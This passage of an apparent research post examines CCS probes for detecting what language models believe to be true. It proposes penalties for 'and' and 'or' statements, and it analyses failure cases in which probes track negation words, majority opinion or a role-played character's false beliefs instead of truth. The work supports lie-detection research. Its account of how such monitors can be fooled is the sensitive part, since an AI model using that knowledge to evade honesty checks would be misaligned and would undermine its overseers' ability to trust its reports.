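A probe may also track whether the model treats a statement as true without tracking how confident it is. Premise 2 then doesn't apply to the probe, and incoherence in its outputs isn't evidence of how well or badly it detects truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that training pushes CCS probes towards extreme outputs whatever the model's credences are, so the probes can at best reveal which statements a model believes, not how strongly. Suppose a model's actual credences are 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its negation. A probe that outputs these values has a consistency penalty of 0 but a confidence penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. Changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the confidence penalty to 0.0001 and keeps the consistency penalty at 0.

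Logistic regression has a better training objective, because its penalty is lowest when its outputs match how often statements are true. But these frequencies are for statements with similar activations, and are not the model's credences. A statement may also get a middling score because of an unrelated feature, such as the size of the city it mentions.

A probe that reads credences perfectly can still fail a check that turns its outputs into the labels "true" and "false" and compares the labels with the truth table. Suppose two independent statements have credences of 0.7 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels both of them true. It gives their conjunction the correct credence of 0.42 and so labels it false. These labels violate the truth table for "and", even though the credences are coherent.

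*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) discusses the principle that "probably A" and "probably B" don't imply "probably A and B". The standard illustration is the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket will probably lose, but they certainly won't all lose. So a probe for belief with a cut-off and a probe for credence have to pass different tests, and researchers need to say in advance which kind they claim to have. The tests agree for statements the model is nearly certain about, so such statements are reasonable for testing whether a probe tracks truth, but bad for testing whether it tracks degrees of belief.

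### Adding "and" and "or" to CCS

The laws for compounds could also help to train a probe. After CCS did poorly on compound answers to TruthfulQA questions, the researcher who ran the tests suggested adding conjunctions and disjunctions to its loss. The three coherence tests translate into three penalties, where each p is the probe's output for one statement:

sum = (p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B))²

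conjunction = max(0, p(A and B) − min(p(A), p(B)))²

disjunction = max(0, max(p(A), p(B)) − p(A or B))²

These penalties would identify which of CCS's two groups contains the true statements, which the original loss does not do. Replacing every output p with 1 − p leaves the sum penalty unchanged, but not the other two. Suppose A is true and B is false. A correct probe outputs 1 for A and the disjunction, and 0 for B and the conjunction. The reversed probe swaps these values, so it scores the conjunction above A and the disjunction below B, and both penalties equal 1.

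Probability constraints on "and" and "or" statements could also rule out some of the features that CCS finds in place of truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on LLaMA 30b, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. It was detecting the word "not", so its outputs for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

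The new penalties would catch this probe on compounds that join an affirmative part to a negated one, but not on compounds whose parts are all affirmative. If every part is affirmative, the probe gives 1 to both parts, their conjunction and their disjunction, so all three penalties are 0. In "Paris is in France or Dortmund is not in Germany", the parts get 1 and 0. The compound contains "not", so it gets 0 whether it uses "and" or "or", and the sum and disjunction penalties are both 1. Training sets for this method should therefore include compounds that combine affirmative and negated parts.

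The penalties can also distinguish truth from popular opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe might detect what most people believe. In a group of three people who each accept or reject every statement, suppose Ann and Ben accept A, while Ben and Cal accept B. Majorities accept A and B separately, but only Ben accepts "A and B". A probe for majority opinion gives 1 to A, to B and to their disjunction, but 0 to their conjunction, so the sum penalty is 1. The original CCS loss would be zero, because a majority accepts exactly one of each statement and its negation.

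Another of their examples is "true and commonly believed". They point out that the probabilities of this property and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", always add up to 1. But CCS applies one probe to both a statement and its negation. If a truth is obscure, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property gives 0 to each, and the original consistency penalty is 1. Obscure facts in the training data would therefore increase this probe's penalty even without compound statements.

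The table shows which probes the penalties can exclude:

| What the probe does | Original CCS loss | Sum penalty | Conjunction and disjunction penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 to everything | excludes it | 0 | 0 |
| Tracks truth with the labels reversed | 0 | 0 | exclude it |
| Detects "not" | 0 | excludes it if parts are mixed | exclude it if parts are mixed |
| Reads atomic statements correctly and averages compounds | 0 if applied only to atomic statements | 0 | exclude it |
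| Tracks what is true in a consistent fiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the hardest case. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is a probe that detects whether a sentence is true in some other possible world. "And", "or" and "not" work the same way there as in the real world, so no coherence penalty can rule the probe out, no matter how many logical forms the training data include.

This problem could arise in practice, because language models can play characters with false but fairly consistent beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. It tested eight existing probes and found that many failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, especially when both came from the same character. A CCS probe trained on text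 like this could track the character's beliefs instead of the truth and still have a loss near zero.

Ruling out a probe whose outputs follow a fiction requires some information about the real world. A small set of statements with known truth values might be enough. CCS is appealing partly because it needs no labels, and this check would lose that advantage, but it would need far fewer labels than training a probe on them.

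A probe trained with these penalties to satisfy the rules for "and" and "or" would probably pass coherence tests on similar sentences, whether or not the model has coherent credences. Researchers would therefore have to test it on forms absent from training, such as conjunctions of three statements or pairs in which one statement implies the other.
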